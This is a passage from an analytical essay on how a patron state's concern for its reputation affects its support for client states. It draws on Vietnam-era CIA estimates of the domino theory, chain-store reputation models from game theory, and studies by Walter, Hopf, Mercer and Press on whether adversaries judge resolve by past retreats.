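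Nixon and Kissinger seem to have overestimated how much American support for Pakistan China expected. When Chinese diplomats asked for an urgent meeting on 12 December 1971, Kissinger thought they were about to announce military action in support of Pakistan, but the diplomats had come to discuss a ceasefire through the United Nations. If China was not willing to fight for Pakistan, it was unlikely to have made American military support for Pakistan a condition of better relations.

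Pakistan gained little from this. Its forces in the east surrendered on 16 December, and East Pakistan became Bangladesh. Kissinger maintained that American pressure had saved West Pakistan, but India probably did not intend to conquer it. When a patron supports a client to send a message to a third country, the support has to be visible, but it can be far less than the client needs.

### Moscow, Beijing and Hanoi

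The Soviet Union may have faced similar pressure over North Vietnam. By the 1960s China and the Soviet Union were openly competing to lead the world's Communist movements, and Beijing accused Soviet leaders of being ready to sell out Hanoi for better relations with Washington. In 1965, when Moscow proposed joint action to help North Vietnam, Chinese newspapers denounced the proposal as a cover for betrayal, so North Vietnam had little need to make such complaints itself.

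In August 1967, Johnson's advisers were considering a deal with Moscow over Vietnam. The CIA concluded that the Soviet Union would refuse because accepting would damage its standing among its allies, according to a footnote in *Foreign Relations, 1964-1968, Volume V, Vietnam 1967*, the official documentary record. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Southeast Asia After Vietnam* (1968) described Soviet support for Hanoi as a "self-imposed obligation" and predicted that Moscow would show little interest in backing other insurgencies in the region once that obligation ended.

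These are American inferences about Soviet motives, and officials preoccupied with their own reputation may have assumed that Moscow had the same worry. Soviet leaders had other reasons to send weapons. The war tied down American forces, and a cut in aid might have pushed Hanoi towards China, which would have been a direct loss for Moscow whatever other Communist parties thought. The CIA also expected Hanoi to reject the 1967 deal because it would probably have made North Vietnam more dependent on China. Having two suppliers gave Hanoi room to bargain with each, apart from any concern either had for its reputation.

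### Doubts inside the government

Some of the best-informed critics of the domino theory worked for the American government. On 9 June 1964 the Board of National Estimates, the CIA's senior forecasting group, assessed the theory in *Would the Loss of South Vietnam and Laos Precipitate a "Domino Effect"* (1964). The board did not expect a shock wave to pass from one country to the next. It thought that no country in the region, with the possible exception of Cambodia, would quickly succumb, and that any further spread of Communism would take time, during which circumstances might change.

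The board nevertheless expected failure to "seriously debase the credibility" of American will and capability in the region, especially because the United States had committed itself so persistently and publicly. It predicted that Thailand would almost certainly move towards neutrality. Japan would question its alliance and probably restrict American bases somewhat further, without changing its basic policy. The board added that American power in the Far East rested on the island chain from the Philippines to Japan. As long as the United States could operate from there, it could probably still deter open attacks by China or North Vietnam.

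The board also thought an American failure in Indochina would shake Britain, Australia and Malaysia, which were relying on American support against Indonesia. It expected that they would almost certainly respond by asking Washington for a clear commitment to help defend Malaysia. Losing one client can thus lead others to demand more without driving them away.

William Bundy of the State Department had the memorandum sent out with the papers for a meeting in Secretary of State Dean Rusk's conference room on 15 June. Senior officials therefore had the chance to read it, but it did not stop the escalation. *The US Decision to Go Big*, by the CIA historian Harold Ford, describes policymakers in this period ignoring estimates that did not support their enthusiasm for bombing North Vietnam. In 1965 Under Secretary of State George Ball also warned, in *Cutting Our Losses in South Viet Nam*, that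 more bombing would isolate the United States from its friends and allies.

The CIA returned to the question in September 1967, when nearly half a million American troops were in Vietnam. Richard Helms, the agency's director, sent President Johnson a 33-page paper in a sealed envelope and assured him that no other official would see it. "We are not defeatist out here," he wrote. *The Consequences of Defeat in Vietnam* (Lawrence 2011) finds no other detailed official study of the consequences of defeat between the 1965 escalation and the end of Johnson's presidency.

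The paper drew on the views of more than thirty CIA officials and judged the risks of failure "probably more limited and controllable" than most earlier argument had suggested. The analysts expected Communists to take over Laos and Cambodia. They thought that Malaya, Burma, the Philippines and Indonesia would hold with some American reassurance, as would Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and that most Western Europeans would see that their own case was different. Some governments might even welcome a sign that the United States was using its power more responsibly. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the paper mentions "permanent damage" to the United States abroad. That is hard to reconcile with a passage Lawrence quotes, where the analysts noted that great powers had repeatedly absorbed setbacks "without permanent diminution" of their later role.

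Johnson left no clear record of what he thought of it. Lawrence suggests that he may have believed he could still win or thought the analysts were wrong.

The November 1968 estimate expressed more concern about morale. It described Communist parties in most of Southeast Asia as too weak to exploit a victory in Vietnam quickly. The main danger it identified was that non-Communist governments would lose hope and cut their ties with the United States to placate Hanoi and Beijing. It predicted that most leaders would not panic but would wait to see what the United States did next, particularly in Thailand. It also warned that a bitter debate among Americans could do as much damage as the defeat itself.

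Army and Air Force intelligence dissented, arguing that the estimate seriously understated the impact because the United States had spent so much on South Vietnam that other governments would doubt any American promise afterwards. They expected Laos and Cambodia to come under Communist domination fairly soon, and most mainland governments to eventually seek some accommodation whatever assurances Washington gave. This is a reasonable objection to the good-doctor theory. Heavy spending may show a patron's loyalty, but if the patron still fails, observers may conclude that its loyalty is not worth much.

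### What fell after 1975

North Vietnamese forces took Saigon on 30 April 1975. Communists also took power in Cambodia and Laos that year, but no other country in Southeast Asia followed. Even in Indochina the dominoes did not fall in the expected order, since the Cambodian capital, Phnom Penh, fell thirteen days before Saigon. North Vietnamese troops had operated in both Laos and Cambodia for years. Local causes like this explain the losses of those two countries fairly well, without anyone having to draw a conclusion about whether the United States kept its word.

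Lawrence considers the 1967 paper strikingly accurate. He is right about which countries fell, but the paper was less accurate about how. It judged a spectacular military defeat or a sudden collapse of the South Vietnamese government very unlikely, and expected a negotiated settlement to lead gradually to Communist rule. A settlement did come in 1973, but two years later South Vietnam's army disintegrated within weeks. The survival of the other governments is more impressive because they witnessed a more dramatic defeat than the paper had expected.

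The military dissenters were right that Thailand would change its relationship with the United States. It established relations with China in July 1975 and had American combat forces leave the following year. The Philippines also recognised Beijing but kept its American bases. It is hard to know how much lost confidence contributed to these changes, since Nixon himself had visited Beijing in 1972 and America's Asian allies had good reason to follow. Even specialists were unsure how much danger Thailand faced. *Hanoi, Peking and Moscow Views of Southeast Asia* (Barnes, 1975), a September 1975 memorandum to Kissinger, enclosed a CIA assessment with two conflicting views of the danger.

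Some defenders of the theory also cite the Marxist governments that came to power in Africa in the mid-1970s. But the Ethiopian revolution and the Portuguese coup that led to independence for Angola and Mozambique both took place in 1974, before Saigon fell.

A better defence of the domino theory is that the war kept other Southeast Asian governments from falling. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's prime minister, and Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, argued that American intervention gave those governments a decade to build up their economies and deal with their own insurgents. On this view, the effects of South Vietnam's fall in 1975 are not evidence of what would have followed if it had fallen in 1965.

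The analysts of 1968 partly agreed. They recalled that in 1964 and 1965 the Viet Cong had been winning steadily, while Indonesia's President Sukarno governed in alliance with a powerful Communist party and bullied Malaysia. By 1968 the Vietnamese Communists had suffered terrible losses, Indonesia's army had removed Sukarno and crushed the party, and China was in turmoil. Of these changes, only the Vietnamese Communists' losses clearly resulted from the American war. McGeorge Bundy, Rostow's predecessor as national security adviser, later argued that the destruction of Indonesia's Communist party had itself made a domino effect much less likely.

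The war also created some of the pressure that it supposedly held back. The same analysts thought that Beijing had probably worked with Hanoi to speed up the insurgency in Thailand in 1965, partly to make Washington fear a second front. In June 1964, before the war could have given the region more time, the board predicted that most of the region would not fall quickly. That prediction could have been wrong. According to the CIA's own later study of its analysts' doubts, some of the agency's judgments on Vietnam were badly mistaken. It remains possible that Thailand or Malaysia would have been in serious trouble without the war.

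Even if Lee and Rostow were right, their argument supports only the local mechanism. Singapore may have needed time to grow richer, but that does not show that West Germany would have doubted the American guarantee if the United States had left Vietnam in 1965. Supporting McNaughton's 70 percent requires evidence about how observers judged the United States, and the survival of Southeast Asian governments is not evidence of that.

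### When losses provoke resistance

The domino theory assumes that when a threatening power wins somewhere, most other governments will join it or make terms with it, which political scientists call bandwagoning. One loss would then lead to another. But governments may instead arm themselves and seek allies against the threatening power, which is called balancing. If most do this, a loss can make the next one less likely.

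*Dominoes and Bandwagons* (1991), a collection edited by Robert Jervis and Jack Snyder, examines whether states more often balance against a threat or bandwagon with it. Jervis argues that domino effects can limit themselves, because an aggressor's success alarms countries that had ignored it, and a defender that has lost once may work harder to avoid losing again. Stephen Walt finds that states in Southwest Asia mostly balanced against threats. Deborah Larson adds an important qualification, arguing that leaders with a weak hold on power at home may bandwagon because an arrangement with the stronger side helps them keep their positions.

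Bandwagoning is most likely when a country is weak, close to the threat and has little hope of help. The CIA's forecasts roughly followed this pattern. In 1964 the board expected Cambodia's ruler, Norodom Sihanouk, to speed up his accommodation with the Communists because he already considered their victory inevitable. It expected Malaysia, which was further away and had British protection, to seek more support against its enemies. Thailand was somewhere in between, and what the United States did next could affect its choice.

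The winners also fought each other. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978 and overthrew its Communist government, and China attacked Vietnam two months later. With Vietnamese troops now near its border, Thailand worked with China to supply Cambodian resistance forces and sought more American weapons. Thailand was balancing against Vietnam, which is nearly the opposite of what the domino theory predicts.

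But a country can balance against an enemy without remaining loyal to its old patron. Thailand resisted Vietnam partly by finding a second protector, which presumably made it less dependent on Washington. A patron could therefore lose influence over its other clients even if none of them joined the enemy. That loss is much smaller than the one Johnson and McNaughton feared, and a client that warns of a general collapse is probably exaggerating its patron's stake. The allies most likely to defect outright are weak and exposed, like Laos, and losing them hurts a patron less than losing Japan or West Germany would.

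## When defending a reputation is rational

When McNaughton gave reputation 70 percent of the weight in Vietnam, he did not say how many allies would react to a defeat, or how strongly. A patron deciding whether a client is worth keeping to protect its own reputation needs at least a rough answer to both questions.

### The size of the stake

Suppose a patron can save a one-off cost c by abandoning a client. Each of its N other partners gives it cooperation worth v per period. These partners see the abandonment with probability q, and if they do, each permanently cuts its cooperation by a share s. The patron therefore expects to lose N × q × s × v per period, starting in the next period.

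With a discount factor of δ, a loss of 1 in the next period counts as δ today, the same loss a period later counts as δ², and so on. The sum δ + δ² + δ³ + … equals δ/(1 − δ), so the reputational stake is:

L = [δ/(1 − δ)] × N × q × s × v

Let c be 10, N be 10, v be 1, q be 1 and δ be 0.9, so that δ/(1 − δ) is 9. If the partners would cut their cooperation by a fifth (s = 0.2), L is 9 × 10 × 1 × 0.2 × 1 = 18. This is more than the 10 the patron would save by leaving, so the patron should stay. If they would cut it by only a tenth (s = 0.1), L is 9 and the patron should leave, provided the client has no value of its own. The break-even point is a cut of about 11 percent. Governments probably cannot estimate s precisely enough to be sure whether it is above or below that point.

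Most of the scholarly dispute about reputation is in effect about the value of s. A government can count its allies and has some idea of what each is worth, but it has to guess what they would conclude from how it treats somebody else. Sceptics think allies would conclude very little, which puts s near zero.

Client leverage depends on the patron's estimate of s, even if that estimate is wrong. If the patron believes s is 0.2, L is 18, so the client can keep support costing 10 and demand up to 8 more. If the client can persuade the patron that s is 0.3, L rises to 27 and the limit on new demands rises to 17. If s is actually 0.1, the patron could then pay up to 27 to avoid a loss of 9.

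If the patron has an even chance of leaving unnoticed, q is 0.5 and L falls from 18 to 9, so it should leave. If the client announces its mistreatment to everyone, q returns to 1 and the patron should stay. Patience also matters, because the savings come now and the losses come later. With s at 0.2, the patron should stay only if δ is at least 0.83. If the partners forgive the patron after five periods, L is only about 7.4, even with δ at 0.9.

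The calculation also depends on c being a single payment. If supporting the client costs 10 in every period, leaving saves 100 in present value, compared with an L of 18. Concern for reputation can therefore justify one expensive rescue much more easily than decades of subsidy.

Partners may also react in opposite ways. Suppose four of the ten would cut their cooperation by 30 percent, but the other six dislike the client and would increase theirs by 10 percent. The net loss per period is 4 × 0.3 − 6 × 0.1 = 0.6, and L is 5.4. During the First Taiwan Strait Crisis, when most American allies wanted the Nationalists off the offshore islands, L may have been even smaller. A patron that expects a retreat to embolden its adversaries must also count the losses from the extra challenges.

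### The chain-store paradox

So far s has been an assumption. Observers may have no clear reason to expect a patron that abandoned one client to abandon another, since the second may be worth much more to it. Even if all the clients are alike, there is a well-known argument that a rational observer should learn nothing from the patron's past conduct. The economist Reinhard Selten set it out in *The Chain Store Paradox*, a 1974 working paper published in a journal in 1978.

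A chain store has branches in several towns and faces one possible competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter the market, and each can see what happened in the earlier towns. The payoffs are from Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982). If the competitor stays out, it gets 0 and the store gets a, which is more than 1. If the competitor enters and the store shares the market, the competitor gets b, which is between 0 and 1, and the store gets 0. If the store fights by slashing its prices, the competitor gets b − 1, which is a loss, and the store gets −1.

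In the last town, no later competitor is watching, so the store would lose 1 by fighting and gain nothing. It will share the market, and the last competitor, knowing this, will enter. Fighting in the second-to-last town therefore cannot deter the last competitor, so the store has no reason to fight there either. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, applies this reasoning, called backward induction, to twenty markets, working back from the twentieth to the first. Backward induction implies that every competitor enters and the store never fights, even though it seems sensible to fight the first few competitors to frighten off the rest.

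A patron would be in the chain store's position if an adversary could challenge its twenty clients one after another and each client was worth less than the cost of defending it. It would abandon the twentieth client, and therefore the nineteenth, and so on back to the first. Defending the first client would do nothing for the patron's reputation, because the adversary would still expect it to give way next time. This conclusion is hard to believe because, as Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, a competitor who reasoned this way would expect the store not to fight even after watching it fight every previous competitor.

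Selten found the conflict between the theory and plausible behaviour disturbing. He thought that explaining how people really behave would require a theory of limited rationality.

### What a small doubt can do

The two papers from 1982 still assume rational players but change what those players know. Kreps and Wilson suppose competitors assign a small probability p to the store being "strong", meaning it prefers fighting to sharing. A strong store gets 0 when it fights and −1 when it shares. A "weak" store has the ordinary payoffs, and only the store knows which kind it is.

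A strong store always fights, so a store that shares a market even once proves that it is weak, and every later competitor then enters. This gives a weak store a reason to fight. Fighting costs it 1, but it keeps later competitors unsure whether it is weak, and each competitor that stays away is worth more than 1.

Let n be the number of competitors left, including the one about to decide. That competitor stays out if p is above bⁿ and enters if p is below it. If b is 0.5 and ten competitors are left, the threshold is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, so a one-in-a-thousand chance that the store likes fighting is enough to keep the next competitor out.

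The threshold is so low because each fight is strong evidence. With b at 0.5, a competitor will enter only if it thinks the store is at least as likely to give way as to fight. If the store then fights, the probability that it is strong at least doubles. Starting from one in a thousand, ten doublings would take that probability above 1, which is impossible, so no more than about ten competitors can find entry worth the risk.

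Suppose a patron has 32 clients, the number of treaty allies the United States had in 2015, and an adversary can challenge them one at a time. The adversary gains 0.5 whenever the patron gives way, loses 0.5 whenever the patron fights, and believes there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the patron would be glad to fight for any client. It will leave the first 23 clients alone, even those the patron values least, because at least ten challenges remain each time. If it did test one of the first 22, a patron that saw no value in that client would still defend it, because giving way would expose all the rest. Such a patron would defend the 23rd only about half the time, which is just enough to deter the adversary.

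The numbers depend heavily on the adversary's payoffs. If b is 0.9, the adversary has a lot to gain from a retreat and little to lose from a fight. The threshold with ten challenges left is then about 0.35, and a one-in-a-thousand doubt deters the adversary only when at least 66 challenges remain, which is more clients than any patron has to lose one by one.

Milgrom and Roberts get a similar result from a different uncertainty. Their store always loses by fighting, but competitors suspect it of following a fixed rule, such as always fighting. The store's reputation is worth more when the store has more competitors left to face and when it cares more about the future, just as L rises with N and δ. Kreps and Wilson find that an impatient store does not defend its reputation. If a is 2, for example, a weak store with a discount factor below one third gives way to the first competitor that enters.

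Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with the observation that a store can have reason to defend its reputation even if every competitor knows it is weak, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. By the same reasoning, a patron could defend a client even if no government believes the patron cares about that client, because each government is unsure what the others believe.

A patron's concern for its reputation can also work against clients. Suppose each client decides in turn whether to demand more aid, and refusing hurts the patron more than paying, perhaps because the client will make trouble. A patron with many clients then has a reason to refuse the first one anyway, so that the others do not ask. Whether concern for reputation favours the client therefore depends on whether the patron wants to look loyal or hard to exploit.

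A client that bargains with the same patron for decades can build a reputation too. When Kreps and Wilson allow both sides to build reputations, the game becomes a contest of endurance in which each side keeps taking losses, hoping the other will give in first. A client may carry out a threat over a small matter, even at a loss to itself, so that the patron will believe its next threat.

These models show that defending a worthless client can be rational, but not that any particular patron should do it. Kreps and Wilson "plead guilty" to the charge that the reputations in their model are unusually easy to shatter, because a single retreat destroys them completely. They also suspect that an analyst could get almost any result from the theory by choosing the initial doubt cleverly enough. An official who invokes this logic therefore has to show that real adversaries hold the kind of doubt that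 makes the defense rational.

### When the argument fails

A reputation loses its value as the last challenge approaches. Suppose p is 0.1 and b is 0.5. With four competitors left, the next one stays out because p is above the threshold of 0.0625. With three left, the threshold rises to 0.125, so the next competitor enters, and a weak store fights only a third of the time. If the store does fight, the probability that it is strong rises to 0.25, which leaves the following competitor indifferent between entering and staying out. In the last town, a weak store always gives way. A patron that has announced it is leaving a region, and has only two or three clients left to protect there, is in much the same position, so those clients should expect little help from its concern for reputation.

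Backward induction cannot start if nobody knows which challenge will be the last. Milgrom and Roberts show that a credible threat to fight is then possible even without any doubt about the store. But they also find many other equilibria, or patterns of behaviour in which no player would gain by changing course alone, so an open-ended relationship does not guarantee that a reputation will matter.

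Observers must also think that the case resembles their own. In *SDM*, a study of self-determination movements, Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2018) argue that beating a weak challenger is unlikely to deter a strong one. They add that independence for Puerto Rico, an unincorporated territory, would not necessarily set a precedent for Texas, a state. So N should include only the partners that see themselves in the abandoned client's position. If four of the ten partners in the first example do, L is 7.2, well below the 10 that the patron would save. McNaughton's suggestion to publicise what was uniquely hopeless about South Vietnam was an attempt to reduce N.

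In the chain-store game, everyone sees exactly what the store did. Allies usually see something less clear, such as a late delivery that could be due to neglect or to a factory problem. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, study one long-lived player facing a series of short-lived ones, who see only a noisy signal of its conduct. They prove that the long-lived player cannot permanently keep a reputation for behaviour that would not be an equilibrium if everyone knew its true type.

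Small lapses do little damage to a very good reputation. Suppose allies receive bad news in 10 percent of periods from a loyal patron and in 30 percent from a half-hearted one. If they are 50 percent sure that their patron is loyal, one piece of bad news lowers this to 25 percent. If they are 99 percent sure, their confidence falls only to 97 percent. A half-hearted patron with an excellent reputation therefore loses almost nothing by neglecting an ally once, so it is tempted to do so again. Over time the bad news accumulates until the allies know what kind of patron they have. When observers see everything, one lapse reveals this immediately, and the fear of exposure can make a half-hearted patron behave loyally indefinitely.

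A reputation can still be worth defending for a long time before it wears out. Cripps and colleagues accept earlier results showing that a patient player can expect high returns from a reputation at the start of a relationship. They suggest that a lasting reputation needs a source of new uncertainty, such as a chance that the player's type changes. Elections may provide this for a democratic patron, since its allies have to work out each new leader's intentions.

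Concern for reputation can also lead a patron to make bad decisions. Suppose motorists are afraid of dishonest mechanics who replace every engine. An honest mechanic who finds a car that needs a new engine may do a cheap repair instead, to avoid looking dishonest. Motorists who expect this have no reason to visit any mechanic, so the honest one loses his business. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) construct a model where the wish to look good in the current period destroys everything the two sides could have gained from dealing with each other.

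A patron that fears looking disloyal could make a similar mistake. It might follow a reckless client into a war that its other allies oppose, and those allies might then keep their distance. But Ely and Välimäki also find that the losses are avoidable when all parties have long-run objectives. Alliances often last for decades, so such a complete collapse seems unlikely between states. The danger is probably greatest when a leader cares mainly about how one decision will look before the next election.

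### Governments and separatists

Patrons have too few clients, and abandon them too rarely, for a good statistical test of these models. Governments that face separatist movements provide more cases. If a government grants autonomy to one ethnic group, others may ask for it too, so a government with many groups has a reason to refuse early demands. The political scientist Barbara Walter tested this idea. According to Bormann and Savun's *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, her theory applies when a government expects further demands that resemble the present one, and when other groups can see what it does but are unsure of its resolve.

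Walter (2006), in *Building Reputation*, used data on separatist movements between 1956 and 2002, and her main analysis covered 86 movements in 51 countries. She scored each government's largest concession on a scale from 0 to 3, where 0 is nothing, 1 is a reform that does not involve territory, 2 is territorial autonomy and 3 is independence. She used the number of ethnic groups in the country as a proxy for the number of possible future challengers.

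Governments with more ethnic groups conceded less. The coefficient on the number of groups was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.05, so the effect was just statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Walter also found that governments that refused one challenger were less likely to face a second or third. This fits the theory, although few groups may want to challenge a government strong enough to refuse.

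In *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, Tingley and Walter had paid subjects play a version of the chain-store game in a laboratory. The subjects generally built reputations and benefited from doing so, but some did not respond to the incentives as the model predicted. The experiment is good evidence that people can understand this kind of strategy. It is weaker evidence about governments, whose opponents differ from one another far more than the players in a laboratory game do.

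The statistical result has not held up well. Sambanis and colleagues identified 450 separatist movements in the period Walter studied. Her data covered only 86, and violent movements were overrepresented among them. They also found many mistakes in how she scored concessions. She recorded none for the Nagas and Tripuris, who received their own states within India, or for the Eritreans, who gained independence from Ethiopia.

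For the 51 movements that appear in both datasets, Walter recorded no concession in 59 percent of cases. Sambanis and colleagues recorded none in only 4 percent, or 16 percent when they counted only concessions that governments had carried out almost in full. When they replaced her scores with their own for these movements and changed nothing else, the coefficient shrank from −0.10 to −0.04, or to −0.01 with the stricter scores, and neither new estimate is distinguishable from zero.

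Her result was fragile even with her original data. Almost a tenth of her cases came from India, the most ethnically diverse country in the sample, and leaving India out halved the coefficient and made it statistically insignificant. The result also lost significance when Sambanis and colleagues stopped treating movements in the same country as independent. In a new analysis of 101 movements between 1945 and 2012, they found no sign that governments with more ethnic groups conceded less. With the stricter scores, such governments conceded significantly more.

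Sambanis and colleagues doubt that the number of ethnic groups is a good measure of how much a government should worry about precedent, since many of those groups may be content, weak or in a completely different legal position. They do not conclude that governments ignore precedent. If they are right, the evidence counts against a crude version of the theory, in which every onlooker is a potential challenger, but does not rule out a version in which only some are.

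Bormann and Savun used data on 723 ethnic groups in 120 states between 1946 and 2013 to test whether a group was more likely to start a territorial civil war after seeing another group in the same country win concessions. Autonomy granted after fighting was followed by more new wars, mainly among groups that had neither autonomy nor a place in the central government. For those groups, the chance of starting a war rose by more than 2.5 percentage points in the first year after the concession. Groups that already had autonomy or a share of power showed no such effect.

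Bormann and Savun found no sign that concessions made without fighting set off new wars, but that estimate is imprecise, so the contrast with concessions made after fighting is weaker than it looks. The effect of concessions after fighting also faded almost to nothing within ten years. Some of this fading comes from their assumption that a concession's influence halves every three years, so it shouldn't be read as a measure of how long governments' reputations last.

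In one example, the Indian government of the 1950s granted demands from largely peaceful language movements, and this did not set off organised armed revolts. By 1989, after Delhi had signed agreements with several armed groups, a rebel leader from the Bodo people of north-east India said that the government "agrees to negotiate only with those groups that show their force". He had learned that force worked, which is a more specific lesson than that the government was weak.

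Clients may learn in a similar way to separatists, though the comparison is loose because separatists want to leave the state while clients want to keep their protector. If a patron gives extra weapons only to the allies that complain most loudly, the others may conclude that they should complain too. The patron's attempt to protect its reputation for loyalty would then encourage more demands.

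## Whether adversaries judge resolve by past retreats

In the chain-store game, every later challenger infers from a single retreat that the store is weak. American officials often expected their adversaries to reason the same way. Secretary of State Dean Rusk warned that if American commitments became unreliable, the communist world would draw conclusions leading "to our ruin and almost certainly to a catastrophic war". In books published between 1994 and 2005, the political scientists Ted Hopf, Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press each searched the historical record for this reasoning and found little of it.

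Much of a client's leverage depends on whether adversaries judge a patron's resolve by its past retreats. Clients often warn that abandoning them would embolden the patron's enemies. If adversaries ignore past retreats, that part of the reputational stake, L, is zero, and a client can appeal only to what other allies would think.

### Soviet lessons from American defeats

Hopf's *Peripheral Visions* (1994) examines what Soviet leaders concluded from American conduct in the Third World. Some cases favored Moscow, including Vietnam, Angola, Ethiopia, Iran and Nicaragua, while others, such as Ghana and Grenada, were setbacks. If Rusk was right, each American defeat should have led Soviet leaders to expect less resistance in Europe or East Asia. Hopf found no sign that it did, even after Vietnam, where the United States had staked its reputation heavily.

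Hopf concluded that neither Leonid Brezhnev nor Mikhail Gorbachev learned what American officials hoped they would from US efforts against Soviet expansion in the Third World. The officials assumed that these efforts reassured Western Europe, but Brezhnev thought they had the opposite effect.

Hopf counts the Middle East between 1967 and 1980 largely as a success for deterrence. His evidence comes mostly from public statements by Soviet leaders and commentators, which may differ from what they thought. But Soviet leaders had an obvious motive to advertise American weakness, so it is fairly telling that they did not predict American retreats in more important places.

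### Welcome and unwelcome behaviour

In *Reputation and international politics* (1996), Mercer compared the predictions of deterrence theory with those of social psychology. He studied the crises over Morocco in 1905–06, Bosnia in 1908–09 and the Moroccan port of Agadir in 1911.

Mercer argues that a reputation forms only when observers attribute behaviour to character rather than circumstances. If a colleague misses a meeting and you blame her carelessness, you have a reason to expect her to miss the next one too, but not if you blame a late train.

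He also argues that people tend to explain behaviour they dislike by character and behaviour they like by circumstances. An adversary is glad when a patron retreats, so it attributes the retreat to circumstances rather than weakness. An ally that wanted the patron's help is dismayed by the same retreat and blames the patron's character.

The Bosnian crisis illustrates what Mercer's theory predicts. Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia in 1908. Serbia objected and looked to Russia for support, but in March 1909 Germany demanded that Russia accept the annexation, and Russia gave in. According to the theory, German officials should have attributed this to Russia's circumstances, such as the state of its army after its defeat by Japan. They would then have had no reason to expect a rearmed Russia to give in again. Serbian officials should have concluded that Russia lacked resolve.

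Mercer's theory makes four predictions about a patron:

| Observer | If the patron stands firm | If the patron gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Dislikes it and credits the patron's character, so a reputation for resolve can form | Likes it and credits circumstances, so no reputation for weakness forms |
| Ally that wants help | Likes it and credits circumstances, so no reputation for resolve forms | Dislikes it and blames the patron's character, so a reputation for weakness can form |

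If this is correct, a client that warns its patron about emboldened enemies is mistaken or bluffing, but one that warns about disappointed allies may have a point. The patron also cannot solve the problem by being generous. *Reputation as a Means of Deterrence and Compellence* (2024), an essay by Yuji Maeda for the Japanese defence research institute NIDS, describes how an ally might attribute its patron's protection to the ally's own economic value. The patron then gets no credit for helping but is still blamed for refusing. A client that thinks like this will never feel reassured for long, so it can keep making the same complaint.

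Mercer concludes that a reputation for resolve is not worth fighting for. This follows easily enough when only adversaries are watching a retreat. It is less obvious when allies are watching, since a patron might sacrifice something to avoid a bad reputation with them even if it cannot earn a good one. Under Mercer's theory, a patron can also earn a reputation for resolve among its adversaries by standing firm, but this may add little if, as he believes, leaders already tend to think their adversaries are resolute.

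According to NIDS, Dale Copeland objected that long-standing allies may see each other as being on the same team. People explain their own side's behaviour more generously, so such an ally might credit its patron with real resolve.

Some adversaries also seem to contradict Mercer's claim that a retreat creates no reputation for weakness among those who welcome it. *Militant Islam and the Futile Fight for Reputation* (2007) challenges the claim by examining how militant Islamists perceived American and Soviet interventions in Muslim countries from the 1980s onwards. It also argues that their biases kept them from seeing resolve when a superpower stood firm. With such an audience, a patron can damage its reputation by leaving but cannot improve it by staying. The article still warns against going to war for reputation.

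### Bluffs over Berlin

In November 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin, then let the deadline pass. He made a similar demand in 1961 and dropped that too. If past behaviour determines credibility, Western officials should have taken his threats less and less seriously.

In his 2001 doctoral thesis, *What causes credibility?*, Press used American and British archives to test two hypotheses about how leaders predict whether an adversary will carry out a threat. The first is that they look at whether it has kept its word in the past. The second is that they look at whether it has the power to carry out the threat and an important interest in doing so. He found that Soviet credibility grew between 1958 and 1962 despite years of unfulfilled threats, as the second hypothesis predicts.

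The growth in Soviet credibility alone does not show that the bluffs had no effect. If rising Soviet power added 20 points to Soviet credibility and the bluffs took away 5, credibility would still have risen by 15. Press's evidence about how officials reasoned is more persuasive. John Mitton's *Selling Schelling Short* (2015), which criticises the sceptics, reports that Press found no case of leaders citing an adversary's past behaviour when deciding whether to believe its current threat.

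Press's book, *Calculating Credibility* (2005), also covers Germany in the 1930s. Britain and France had repeatedly given way to Hitler, most famously at Munich in 1938, when they agreed to let him take part of Czechoslovakia. But Press (2004) argues in *The Credibility of Power* that German leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured the Allies, and dismissed them once it shifted towards Germany.

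Hitler's best-known remark on the subject suggests that adversaries do judge resolve by past retreats. In 1939 he said, "Our enemies are worms. I saw them at Munich." Taken literally, this is a judgment of character based on a retreat he had welcomed, which neither Mercer nor Press would predict. The National Interest's *American 'Credibility'* gives Press's answer that assessments of the military balance drove much of the reasoning of Hitler and his generals. Hitler also had a reason to belittle the enemy, because he was speaking to military commanders he wanted to reassure about the coming war. But the remark is hard to dismiss entirely, because he evidently expected the commanders to find it convincing.

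Press noticed that the officials who ignored Khrushchev's record worried constantly about their own. *The Politics of "Credibility"*, in The American Conservative, quotes his observation that leaders take care to keep their own commitments but pay no attention to whether their adversaries keep theirs. The article suggests that leaders may assume the other side is more aggressive and less rational than they are. A patron's officials could test a client's warning by asking how much weight they give to an enemy's past retreats.

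Press thinks that some threats are not credible, but that people will believe one backed by power and interest "even if the country has bluffed in the past" (quoted in Marquez 2014, *Daryl Press in "The Atlantic"*). By this reasoning, abandoning a client of little value could even make a patron more credible elsewhere by freeing its forces. Troops no longer tied down in South Vietnam, for example, were available to defend Europe.

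### Where estimates of interest come from

Governments can count a patron's tanks and aircraft, but they may have to judge its interest in a distant client from what it has done in similar cases. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo therefore object that Press treats past behaviour and current interests as competing explanations, when leaders may use past behaviour to estimate current interests.

Their main example is Argentina's 1982 invasion of the Falkland Islands, a British territory. The Argentine foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, had concluded from Britain's conduct over Suez in 1956 and later over Rhodesia that it would negotiate rather than fight. During the crisis, Argentine officials said that Britain did not value the islands enough to go to war. A historian who read only the records of the crisis would conclude that Argentina had judged Britain by its interests, and would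 count the case in Press's favour.

Costa Méndez's inference was wrong. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo point out in *What American Credibility Myth?* (2016) that the British did not think of the Falklands as a colony and fought to get them back. The case suggests that adversaries do learn from past retreats, although they may draw the wrong lesson.

Press accepts that reputation would matter if leaders used an adversary's record to estimate its interests, but his research concentrates on the reasons leaders gave during crises. This is a good objection to his findings, but it also makes reputation harder to test. If officials can rely on an adversary's record without mentioning it, their silence is no longer evidence that reputation doesn't matter. Anyone who thinks it does then has to show that estimates of a state's interests changed after it backed down.

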